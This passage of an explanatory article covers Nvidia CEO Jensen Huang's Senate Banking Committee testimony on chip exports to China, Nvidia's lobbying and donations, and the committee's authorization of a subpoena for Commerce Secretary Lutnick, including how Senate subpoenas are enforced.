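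Some of Warren's evidence does not fully support her claims. She said Nvidia had sold "nearly a million advanced chips to China", including to Chinese military companies. But Nvidia could legally sell weaker chips, such as the H20, to China until April 2025, so the total alone is not evidence of a violation. Also, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knew it was false. Huang answered that he had "made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

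Warren's later questions were more damaging to the administration than to Huang. She asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, and he said, "Not that I recall." He also said that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement agency had asked him to preserve or hand over records, according to CBS News. If he is right, the Justice Department's statement that it has no evidence against him means much less, because investigators had not questioned the most obvious witness. They may have had good reasons to start with Megaspeed, but then it would be too early to clear Huang.

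Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, asked Huang why he wanted to sell chips to a country he agreed was a threat. Huang said older generations of American technology should be able to compete abroad if the government permitted it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable" and suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety.

Huang's answer was close to the administration's policy, which lets companies apply to sell older H200 chips but not Blackwell chips. Britt's objection therefore applies to Trump's decision as much as to Huang's wish to sell. The exchange had little immediate effect on Nvidia's business, since the company had said in November that it would stop shipping H200s to China.

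Britt also asked how Nvidia keeps its chips from the affiliates of restricted customers. Huang said the company was still investigating firms linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about from recent news reports. The admission was awkward for a company that says it investigates customers carefully, because journalists had found connections that its export control team had missed.

Ricketts focused on the board and asked whether Huang had misled its members. Huang said he "did not volunteer" his affairs to them and that they had not asked him directly until recently. Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say." He wanted the committee to subpoena board members to ask what they knew about the relationships and about Huang's departure and return.

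Huang's relationship with Alice Huang matters to export policy if she influenced his decisions or gained information from him. Huang said he met her in late 2023 at a dinner Nvidia held in Southeast Asia for new cloud customers, and first heard that she might have ties to Chinese intelligence from a recent New York Times story. Gallego found this "astounding". He also accused Huang of selling chips to Megaspeed to keep Nvidia's share price high, and said he did not think Huang had done it out of love.

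While Huang was testifying, Trump posted that the federal investigation of Nvidia "should be strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). A White House spokesperson told Newsweek that the administration had consistently wanted the most advanced chips to go to American developers and "not Chinese shell companies".

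### Nvidia's lobbying and donations

Warren has argued since June that Nvidia bought influence over export policy. In December she expanded her June list of donations, saying that Huang had given $1 million to dine with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, and she put Nvidia's pledge for the White House ballroom at $25 million. She also said that Huang had lobbied successfully against chip restrictions in the 2025 defense bill, and that Trump and the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently hold Nvidia stock.

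On December 3, 2025, exactly a year before the public hearing, Huang met privately with Trump and then with the committee's Republicans, according to Brown's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (2025). Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. In July 2026, a month after declining to testify, Huang had a private dinner with Republican senators. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren asked whether he had been lobbying them to kill the chip bills.

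The timing suggests that the meetings may have changed Trump's mind but does not prove it, and companies lobby legally all the time. But Huang's preference for private meetings made it harder to judge what he had asked for, which is why Warren wanted public testimony.

Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat from Maryland, asked Huang about the dinner and the ballroom money, and Huang confirmed that he had been at Mar-a-Lago. Huang did not mention lobbying or donations in his written testimony. He did respond in general terms to complaints about Nvidia's influence, writing that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's job is to comply. This is incomplete, because Nvidia also tries to influence that policy.

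Huang also says in his testimony that America should always get the most advanced chips first. The GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia lobbied against in 2025, had the same aim. Huang may accept the goal but dislike having the government enforce it. Even so, senators who support the bills now in the defense package have reason to ask which measures he would accept.

### The Lutnick subpoena

At the end of the hearing, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, moved to authorize a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear on December 17. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, clashed with him over the motion (Leeman, 2026, *Thom Tillis and Bernie Moreno Duke It Out During Hearing*), but the committee approved it by voice vote. Scott can now compel Lutnick to testify without another vote if the secretary does not appear.

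Tillis had reason to doubt that Lutnick would come. According to Faisal (2026), in *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*, Lutnick had backed out of a public hearing planned for December 10 and agreed only to a private interview, but later committed to a public session. On the morning of Huang's testimony, Lutnick wrote on X that he would attend.

A subpoena is a formal order to testify or hand over documents. Senate rules let each standing committee issue them, and the order tells the witness when and where to appear. If the witness does not comply, the Senate has three ways to respond:

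- **Criminal contempt.** The committee and then the full Senate vote to refer the witness to federal prosecutors. A conviction carries between one month and one year in jail.
- **A lawsuit.** The Senate asks a federal court to order the witness to comply, and the court can punish further refusal.
- **Detention.** The Senate can have its own officers arrest the witness, but it has not done so since the 1930s.

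None of these works well against a cabinet secretary whom the president supports. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has long declined to charge officials who withhold testimony because the president has claimed executive privilege, the right to keep some government discussions confidential. The law that lets the Senate sue does not cover officials who refuse to testify on those grounds with the administration's approval.

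The authorization therefore serves mainly to increase the political pressure to appear. Senators can also apply pressure through holds on nominees. Tillis said Lutnick's hesitation had already led to "two more holds for Commerce positions". A hold is a senator's notice that he will object to a quick vote, which can delay a nominee for months.

A subpoena would be much easier to enforce against Nvidia's directors, who are private citizens, than against government officials. The directors could not normally claim executive privilege, and the Senate could take them to court if they refused to comply. They could still refuse to answer particular questions if the answers might incriminate them. Several senators raised the idea of subpoenaing the directors, but the committee authorized only Lutnick's subpoena that day.

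The directors could be useful witnesses on Huang's private life, and also on what the government told them before they reinstated him and who told them. The committee could ask Lutnick about the same conversations, and about Warren's allegation that his department "reportedly muzzled investigators" looking into Megaspeed.

Pressure on Nvidia is likely to continue into 2027, whatever the Banking Committee does. Democrats take control of the House in January, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has promised an aggressive investigation. On November 30, Jeffries accused House Republicans of trying to bury the scandal, and they questioned Huang for 12 hours the next day.
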